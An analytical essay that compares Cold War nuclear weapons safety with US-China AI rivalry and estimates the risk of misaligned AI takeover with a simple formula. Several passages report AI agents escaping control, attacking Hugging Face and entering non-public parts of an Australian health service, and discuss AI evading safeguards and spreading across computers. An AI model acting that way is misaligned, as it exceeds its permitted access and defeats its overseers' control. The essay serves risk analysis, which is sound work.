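A nuclear weapon must always explode when its owner orders it to, and never explode otherwise. These "always/never" requirements can conflict, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *The final switch*, because every lock or removable part that prevents an accident could also jam or delay the crew in a war. This worry was reasonable, since in the 1960s a faulty safety device in a submarine missile's warhead left the US Navy with almost no confidence that the warhead would work. The Navy eventually had to replace all the warheads of that type.

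Rivalry makes the "always" half more valuable, because a country that fears a surprise attack wants weapons it can use within minutes. Crews of early American bombs kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, sealed-pit weapons had the core built in. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts that a briefing officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". But a year later, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical and safety systems, wrote that keeping weapons ready made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

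### Airborne alert and three crashes

Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its aircraft on the ground, so it kept some in the air with nuclear bombs on board. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* names the command's leader, General Thomas Power, as the architect of these flights and counts 25 nuclear weapons accidents involving Air Force aircraft between 1950 and 1968. The magazine reports as many as 75 armed flights a day during the Cuban missile crisis.

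On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each over 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One of them went through nearly its whole firing sequence:

1. The twisting of the aircraft pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb fell free, its generator switched on the power.
3. The pressure switches, parachute, timer and batteries then worked in turn.
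4. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode.

The other bomb's parachute never opened. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. Sandia engineers later said they knew of more than 30 cases in which people or faults had operated this kind of switch by accident. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that this model of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* is about his report.

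The flights went on for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 hit its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain, killing seven crew members. Conventional explosives in some of the B-52's bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and the Navy took almost three months to recover a bomb from the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and its four bombs broke apart. Strategic Air Command then ended airborne alert.

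The Thule bomber's crew was watching over a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles, so that if the station went silent, they could report whether an attack had destroyed it. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, which would have looked very much like an attack. Sandia's engineers had warned in 1959 that somebody might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

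### Why commanders resisted locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States adopted PALs mainly out of distrust of allies and individual soldiers. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with American bombs, with only one American sentry to stop them from taking off. American law required the United States to keep control of the weapons. President Kennedy stopped sending more of them to NATO allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive.

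Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands in June 1962. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listing four possible aims, from easiest to hardest:

- stopping a single psychotic person
- meeting the legal requirement for American control
- preventing troops from firing without permission in a crisis or battle
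- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. He pointed out that headquarters could release the codes to units in the field if it had to, which would make the weapons as ready as before.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had not wanted any change. A State Department lawyer summed up their position in July 1961 as "all is well with the atomic stockpile program", according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews reprint of notes on declassified records. Commanders worried that a lock might fail, or that the code might not reach them after an attack on headquarters. They accepted locks partly because locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control.

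Fitting locks to nuclear weapons was slow work even with presidential support. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the NATO locks ahead of other work. But when Greece and Turkey came into conflict in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took another two years. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that the Pentagon also put off a decision on locks for long-range missiles at home. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that once those missiles had locks, the code was eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denies this.

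### Twenty-two years to remove the unsafe weapons

The accidents at Palomares and Thule led to a much stricter safety standard. Earlier requirements had often set the odds of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million without specifying whether that applied to each weapon or the whole arsenal. If it applied to each weapon, the odds for an arsenal of 10,000 would be about one in a hundred. From March 1968, a new warhead had to have less than a one in a billion chance of exploding by accident during its normal lifetime, and less than a one in a million chance in any single crash or fire.

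By 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out how to meet this standard. A "strong link" blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a signal that fire or lightning would be extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is an essential part that heat destroys before the strong link can fail, so a fire disables the bomb while the strong link is still working.

In 1974 Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven types of aircraft-carried weapons already in service needed refitting or retirement. The response was "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by the former Sandia engineer William Stevens, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. Some officials were furious when Sandia staff showed them circuit boards that the staff had burned and crushed in tests. A review then found that nobody could calculate how unsafe some of the weapons were. Senior officials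 decided that more studies would be enough, since no weapon had exploded by accident.

In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. They still stayed in service. By 1990 a senator had taken up the problem, laboratory directors had testified to Congress about it, and the Washington Post had exposed it. That December, 22 years after the new standard, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently took the last of these missiles off alert bombers.

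*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) also describes time pressure. Sandia's staff treated delivery dates for new weapons as "absolute requirements", and Stevens knew of none they had missed. Secrecy made it harder to learn from accidents. Bob Peurifoy, who led the campaign for safer bombs, said he had been unaware of many accidents because he couldn't access the reports. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser concluded that the United States was often better at keeping secrets from its own weapon designers than from the Soviet Union.

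### Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

Researchers disagree about whether any organisation can handle such a technology safely for decades. High-reliability theory came from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with few accidents. Its supporters think organisations can keep accidents rare if their leaders put safety first, provide backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists simulating and imagining failures among the recommended practices.

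The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory is more pessimistic. Serious accidents are bound to happen eventually when a system's parts affect each other in unexpected ways and one failure quickly causes the next. Backups can make matters worse by adding complexity, and people who fear blame hide their errors.

For nuclear weapons, high-reliability theory predicts few near misses and a prompt repair after each. Normal accident theory predicts near misses that nobody had planned for, including some caused by safety measures, and slow learning afterwards. Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both against declassified records. He found that the near misses fitted normal accident theory better, although the absence of an accidental war seemed to favour high-reliability theory. The Thule bomber is one of his examples. In another, during the Cuban crisis, a guard in Minnesota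 mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

A near miss can support either theory. A Sandia engineer said of Goldsboro that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that all but one switch had operated. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that findings from high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Reliability also differs from safety, since a bomb that always explodes on impact is very reliable but unsafe.

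The slow repairs support Sagan more strongly than the near misses do, because high-reliability theory depends on learning. But Sandia's safety engineers behaved much as high-reliability theorists recommend. Stevens points out that the engineers stayed for whole careers, while military officers and political appointees soon moved on.

### Which improvements came from rivalry

| Improvement | Main cause | What rivalry did |
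|---|---|---|
| Locks on weapons in Europe, ordered in 1962 | Allies' custody and pressure from Congress | Put the weapons there, then made locks useful for spreading them out |
| End of airborne alert, 1968 | The crashes | Created the alert |
| Safer designs in new bombs, from the mid-1970s | The crashes and Sandia's engineers | Paid for the new bombs |
| Removal of the last unsafe missiles from alert bombers, 1990 | Congress, the press and civilian officials | Made readiness a reason for delay |

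Rivalry improved safety most when safety features were part of something the armed forces wanted anyway, such as a new bomb. They resisted spending money on old weapons that already worked. But without the rivalry, there would have been far fewer weapons and much less reason to keep them on alert. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert altogether in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

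Nuclear weapons safety also suffered after the Cold War, for a different reason. In 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and they sat for hours without a proper guard. Reviews blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. An enemy can keep people alert, so reducing rivalry does not improve every aspect of safety.

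### Restraint after the Cuban crisis

The Cuban crisis frightened both governments into some useful agreements. One, in June 1963, created a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which can stop an accident from looking like an attack. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship, not joining the fighting.

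In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Cuban Missile Crisis helped, but negotiations had begun in 1958, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was another reason. The treaty was also easy to verify, because each side could detect such tests from a distance. The three countries could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the ban. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the treaty did not require any country to give up control of its bombs, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

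The rivals also shared a little safety knowledge. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly hoping the Soviets would adopt something similar. In 1971 the two governments promised to maintain their safeguards and to warn each other of any accident that might start a nuclear war. Fear led them to limit the consequences of an accident, but they kept competing, and the number of warheads in the world rose until 1986.

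### The Soviet record

Much less is known about Soviet accidents. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that the Soviet Union was spending as much as the United States on preventing an accidental launch. In the worst known case of Soviet haste, in October 1960, engineers hurrying to test a new long-range missile worked on it while it was full of fuel. The missile, which had no nuclear warhead, exploded and killed around a hundred people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces. The government said he had died in a plane crash and hid the truth until 1989.

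The Soviet Union also lost several submarines carrying nuclear weapons, including one in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube. But for years it stored many warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft, partly because the Communist Party distrusted military officers. Separate storage made some accidents less likely than they were under the American system of constant alert. Distrust within a country can therefore reduce the risk of accidents, even when distrust between countries adds to it.

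The Soviet Union later built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The system may have reduced the pressure to fire at the first warning, but it also shows how far fear of a rival can push a government towards relying on a machine.

### Why survival is weak evidence

The officials who chose more studies in the 1970s took comfort that no bomb had gone off by accident. But if each of the Air Force's 25 accidents had a 3% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all of them without one would still be 47%. Even at 11% each, it would be about 5%. The record is even weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest, because some of those bombs had no core on board.

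The record also has a survivorship problem. A nuclear explosion in North Carolina would have left plenty of historians, so its absence is ordinary, though weak, evidence of safety. But a war that ended civilisation would have left nobody to study it, so historians in any surviving world will see a record without one. Suppose half of all possible Cold Wars were careful and had a 5% chance of ending civilisation, while the other half were careless and had a 50% chance. About a third of the surviving worlds would be careless ones.

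Some philosophers go further and argue that our survival is no evidence about the risk, because nobody could have observed anything else. Near misses are better evidence because survivors can count them. The long peace between great powers is also ambiguous. 80,000 Hours calculates that if great-power wars kept breaking out at their rate over the past 500 years, there would still be a 20% chance of 80 years without one.

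### How far the analogy holds

A misaligned AI might search for a way round its safeguards, which a bomb can't do. A fire may burn through a bomb's wiring, but it doesn't look for the weakest wire, so engineers could rely on a weak link, a part made to fail in the heat. PALs, the locks against unauthorized use, are a closer comparison because their designers had a human thief or rogue officer in mind, but they didn't have to guard against the weapon itself trying to get round the lock.

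Bombs also can't copy or improve themselves. The four bombs at Thule contaminated one bay, whereas a rogue AI could spread to other computers. Sandia's engineers could study the same model of bomb for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a danger that earlier arms races did not have. We therefore can't use the nuclear record to estimate how likely a takeover is.

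The Cold War record is much better evidence about how organisations behave under pressure. The Pentagon's 2026 demand for new AI models within 30 days resembles Sandia's fixed delivery dates. Its complaint that Claude blocked some tasks resembles the "always" half of the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. Hiding accidents could be as harmful for AI safety as it was for nuclear weapons safety. If the armed forces had classified an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, most alignment researchers could not have learned from it.

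Timing matters most for an estimate. Rivalry put sealed-pit bombs on alert within a few years, but the locks took over a decade, and dealing with the last unsafe missiles took 22 years. If the critical period for AI lasts only three years, the increase in d (the chance that the AI is misaligned and people give it real power) could come in time to matter, but most improvements in the defences would come too late. AI may speed up some repairs, since software is quicker to change than a bomb, but officials would still have to agree to them.

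New bombs needed Peurifoy's signature before they could enter the stockpile, and he refused to sign for any without the new safety devices. This helped a great deal, but he had no such power over the old bombs, which stayed in service for years.

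## Checking against US-China relations from 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have competed over AI itself since at least 2023, so their recent relations are a closer test than the nuclear record. The test is confusing, though, because governments announced many measures that changed little, and some developers became more careful just after Washington stopped requiring them to. Government documents and developers' actions therefore need to be examined separately.

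### From Bletchley to the AI Action Plan

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declare that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials discuss AI risks in Geneva |
| November 2024 | In Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
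| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese AI companies sign safety commitments |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| September 2025 | A revised Chinese framework on AI safety lists loss of control among the risks |

The two governments kept talking despite the tension. Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China two weeks before the Bletchley meeting, and China still attended. But the Geneva talks went badly. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and there was no second round. The nuclear statement in Lima was easier to agree on because neither side had to give up anything it was known to want.

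Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. Fear of China was probably not the main cause. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, only on the day of the revocation. In his replacement order three days later, Trump did make global dominance in AI the goal, but he also criticized ideological bias in AI systems.

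Some American developers added safeguards under their own policies even after the order was gone. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on a new model because it might help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did much the same in July. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Google's closest competitors at the time were American, so the early release looks more like a result of commercial competition than of rivalry with China.

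China had a similar gap between promises and practice. DeepSeek was one of 17 companies that signed the safety commitments, which included testing their models for dangers. A month later it released R1 with almost no safety results, though it published some that September. China's binding rules are stricter. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment, largely to keep out political content that the Communist Party forbids. The Party would want this censorship whether or not it was on good terms with Washington, so these rules are poor evidence about the effects of rivalry.

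The AI Action Plan's full title begins "Winning the Race", and much of the plan is about removing regulations. Yet it also recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, though it gives no budget for this.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Relations were much better than in the spring of 2025, when each country had tariffs of more than 100% on the other's goods.

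At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two countries set up a Board of Trade to lower some tariffs. They were less friendly over AI. In June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Reuters (November 2026) reports that in July talks Chinese officials defended distillation (training on another model's outputs) as a standard technique. Also in July, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

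On 8 September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead of the United States in AI (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Twelve days later he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. According to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), both sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion. This may have helped, since they had quarrelled over the controls in Geneva.

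China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In that setting, a treasury secretary and a vice premier negotiating tariffs can easily trade an AI measure for something else, or drop it when the trade talks go badly.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed on that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept the term "artificial intelligence". The two governments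 also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

Bessent raised expectations before the November meeting. In a speech on 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

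### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The accounts they and their officials gave afterwards differ:

- Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).
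- Trump said they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).
- The Chinese state account has Xi calling for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. It mentions neither the military pledge nor the incident channel (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

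China may well have accepted the military pledge, since it fits what Xi said about human control. But China has not announced the pledge, so it could easily deny having made it, and neither government has proposed a way to check it.

Even if both governments keep the pledge, it would reduce d (the chance that misaligned AI gets real power) only slightly. Bessent said it means that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but governments could interpret "major" and "involved" loosely. American commanders already met Bessent's standard in the Iran war, when the Maven system suggested targets and people approved them. The pledge apparently leaves armed forces free to give AI access to networks, supplies and planning, which could help a misaligned system more than control of weapons would.

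Neither government has publicly confirmed exchanging testing methods. The same week, Trump said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

### Whether the incident channel works

There is no public evidence that either government has used the incident channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. It quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face a crisis.

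OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the US government could not have warned China during that week, and the ministry might have found the intrusion first and drawn its own conclusions.

As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose the developer notices an escape early enough to send a warning in one case out of three, and a prompt warning prevents half of the misunderstandings that would otherwise follow. The channel would then prevent about one misunderstanding in six.

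It could be more useful for asking questions. A government that found a strange AI agent in its networks could ask the other government whether the agent came from its country, and that government could ask its developers to search their records. This would work only if the developers kept good records and answered quickly, and if the first government believed a denial, which it might not do during a crisis.

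The channel also doesn't help other countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. A US-China channel would not have helped Australia, and a rogue AI would have no reason to run only on computers in the US and China.

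### Chips, models and distillation

While setting up these talks, both governments were also restricting what the other could get. The oldest of these measures, the American chip controls, began in October 2022, when the Biden administration limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to hold back Chinese military technology. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those chips too.

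The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened limits on China's access to chips. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the American government got a quarter of the money. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that this came amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy that had led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. So rivalry may explain the long-run policy better than the timing of the November rules.

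Allowing H200 sales seems to have changed less than either supporters or opponents expected. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the controls still protect an American lead in compute, but there is little sign yet that developers are using that lead for safety.

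In June 2026, the US government used export-control law to limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. That legal power existed because of rivalry between countries, though rivalry was not the main motive for using it. Biden's 2023 order similarly relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. A country without such rivalries might have had fewer ways to restrain an AI company quickly.

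On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation isn't illegal, though American developers' terms restrict it. If a rival can copy a new model's abilities cheaply, the developer has a shorter lead and so less time for testing. Developers can protect themselves by hiding their models' written reasoning, but outside researchers study that reasoning, among other things, for signs of misalignment.

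On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover running restricted models abroad, but it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse (AsiaOne, October 2026). That aim may be sincere, but the proposal came five weeks after the distillation accusations, which also suggests retaliation or bargaining.

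Restrictions like these could make both countries less safe if they went much further. Roytburg reports that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. China's draft would probably have left that model available.

### When China was the real reason

Rivalry was the stated reason for a decision if officials cited it. It was a plausible cause if they would probably have decided differently without it, and an excuse if they would have done the same anyway.

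| Measure | Outcome | Reasons officials gave | Part that rivalry probably played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of safety tests | Dropped, January 2025 | Burdens on innovation, ideological bias | Small |
| State AI laws | Senate protected them in July 2025; Trump ordered challenges in December | Conflicting rules, the race with China | Stated reason, partly an excuse |
| Safety commitments by Chinese companies | Adopted, December 2024 | Responsible development | Small |
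| Limits on Anthropic's models | Imposed for about three weeks, June 2026 | Hacking | Supplied the legal power |
| Incident channel | Agreed, September 2026; no known use | Shared risks, misunderstanding | Plausible cause |
| Common limits on frontier AI | Blocked, September 2026 | American leadership, dislike of regulation | Stated reason, largely an excuse for Trump |
| Humans in major military decisions | Announced by Washington, November 2026 | Human control | Plausible cause |

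Opponents of state AI laws, for example, cited China as a reason to block them. In 2025 some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters argued that dozens of different state rules would help China win. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and again justified it partly by a race with adversaries. The argument about China did not persuade the Senate, but it helped Trump justify a policy he already wanted.

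In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That same week, he also told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he claimed that China, too, wanted to leave things as they were. On the day he made the claim about China, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to stay under human control. Trump gave different reasons for the same conclusion in different speeches, which suggests he would have opposed common limits even without a Chinese competitor.

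*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that Trump also cited the threat from China in arguing against people trying to restrict data centres. Many of those people object to electricity prices, water use and noise rather than to unsafe AI. Since the Chinese threat can be cited against any restriction, citing it is little evidence of how much a particular restriction would harm the US.

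For other officials, rivalry may have been a real cause. Bessent seems to believe that falling behind China would be disastrous, but he still proposed the incident channel. These positions are compatible because warning a rival about an escaped AI barely weakens a country's position in the race, whereas slowing down could weaken it a lot.

Governments can also use safety as an excuse to hold back their rivals. Pakistan's representative told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. If China and its partners come to see every American safety proposal as an attempt to deny them technology, they will be less willing to accept the ones that would help.

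The incident channel and the military memorandum are the best examples of tension prompting talks. Both address the danger that one side will mistake an accident for an attack, which exists mainly because the two governments distrust each other. Two friendly governments could have the same conversation over an ordinary phone call, so we should count the channel as undoing part of the harm from rivalry, much like the Cold War hotline.

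### No calm years to compare with

To measure the effect of the rivalry, we would need to see the same few years of AI progress with the United States and China on good terms, but there was no such period. They were already restricting each other's technology when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they were still rivals during every later change in policy.

The summits don't let us separate better relations from fear of AI, either:

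| Meeting | Relations | Recent alarm about AI | Result on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Improving | ChatGPT, Bletchley | Agreement to hold the Geneva talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Fairly stable | Little that was new | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trade truce after a bad year | Little that was new | None announced |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Improving | Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | First AI dialogue came four months later |
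| Washington, September 2026 | Warm | Hugging Face attack, company warnings | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Warm, despite new chip controls | Rise in attacks using AI | Military pledge, announced by one side |

All six meetings took place when relations were stable or improving. There were no AI talks in April 2025, at the height of the tariff war, so tension alone doesn't seem to bring the two governments together. Better relations alone may not be enough either, since the Busan meeting eased the trade war without producing anything on AI safety. The September agreement came when relations were warm and several AI models had recently escaped control. That pattern fits the idea that rivals need both a scare and a reason to trust each other, but six meetings under two American presidents are too little evidence to establish it.

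How the United States and its allies handled AI rules partly makes up for the lack of a comparison period in which US-China relations were good. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a mild declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, although its ally France was the host and China signed. In November 2025 the European Union proposed postponing parts of its own AI law to help its companies compete, although it was not in a military race. Both cases suggest that much of the resistance to AI rules in these years would have existed even if the United States and China had got on well.

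Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they agree on who will staff the incident channel and which incidents to report, improved relations may not be the only cause, because attacks using AI have been rising since September, which also gives both governments a reason to act.

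## Combining the effects into an estimate

We can combine the separate effects using the formula P = b × d × f + (1 − b) × r, where P is the probability of a misaligned AI takeover. The other variables are the probabilities that someone builds takeover-capable AI in the critical period (b), that misaligned AI gets real power (d), that the defences fail (f), and that a takeover happens if such AI comes only later (r).

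The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the estimate.

### Three worked cases

In the first case, the United States and China are on good terms, though AI companies still compete. In the second, the present rivalry continues for years without a war. In the third, a war destroys chip factories in Taiwan.

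| Case | b | d | f | r | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10.0% |
| Long rivalry | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 12.5% |
| Taiwan war | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 12.1% |

Rivalry raises b only slightly, because companies would probably build the AI anyway. It raises d more, because developers cut safety work and armed forces deploy AI early, while tighter security lowers f a little. The war lowers b by cutting off new chips and pushes d slightly higher still. The sum for the war is

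0.6 × 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.081 + 0.04 = 0.121

The war reduces the risk from AI built during the critical period from 9% to 8.1%. But it raises the risk from AI built after that period from 1% to 4%, because it makes AI much more likely to arrive then.

The war raises the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by about two percentage points compared with peace. But it would more likely replace continued rivalry than peace, and compared with rivalry it lowers the risk by 0.4 points.

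### Break-even points

The result for the war depends heavily on r, which is also the hardest input to estimate. If r is the same in peace and in war, the two totals are equal when

0.081 + 0.4r = 0.09 + 0.1r, so r = 0.03

The war therefore lowers the risk only if r is below 3%. If the war raised d only to 0.25, the threshold would be 7.5%. The threshold also changes if r stays at 10% in peace and only the war changes it, or if we compare the war with long rivalry:

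| Comparison | War lowers the risk if r is below (d = 0.30) | The same (d = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| With peace, same r in both | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| With peace, where r stays at 10% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| With long rivalry, same r in both | 11.1% | 14.9% |

At the 3% threshold, AI built after the delay would have to be less than a quarter as dangerous as AI built during the war. That would take a lot of progress on alignment, at a time when researchers might be short of money and chips. The advantage over rivalry would also disappear if hatred left by the war raised r even slightly, from 10% to 11%.

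### Which inputs decide the sign

In the peace case, d × f is 10%, the same as r. AI built in the critical period is therefore no more dangerous than AI built later, so delay alone does not reduce the risk. If the war lowered b to 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance of takeover would be 11.4%, still higher than in peace. Even a war that lowered b to zero would only reduce the risk to 10%, the same as in peace.

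With these inputs, the conflict moves the risk in the same direction as it moves d × f, and b affects only the size of the change. If wartime security brought f below about 33% while d stayed at 0.30, the war would lower the risk. The Cold War record suggests that most such improvements would come too late.

Someone more pessimistic about the next few years could reach the opposite conclusion about the same war. Suppose the war raises d × f by 35%, as in the example, whatever the peacetime value, and lowers b from 0.9 to 0.6. It then reduces the total risk whenever r is below 30% of the peacetime d × f. If d × f is 50% in peace and r is still 10%, the chance of takeover is 46% in peace and 44.5% with the war. People who expect AI to be very dangerous soon and much safer later therefore have the most reason to think that a war could lower the odds.

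In a long rivalry, r hardly matters, because somebody will almost certainly build the AI in the critical period either way. The estimate depends mainly on whether better security offsets carelessness. For that to happen with d at 0.28, f would have to fall from 50% to below 36%.

### Fast and gradual takeover

In a fast takeover by a single system, conflict affects the risk mainly by changing the pace of AI development, because d and f are already close to one. Long rivalry then raises the risk, while a war that destroys chip factories probably lowers it if the war starts early enough to cause a long delay and people use the extra time well.

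In a gradual takeover, people keep handing power to AI whether or not the best models improve quickly, so delaying AI progress helps less. Rivalry and war probably both raise the risk in this case, because they push governments to automate.

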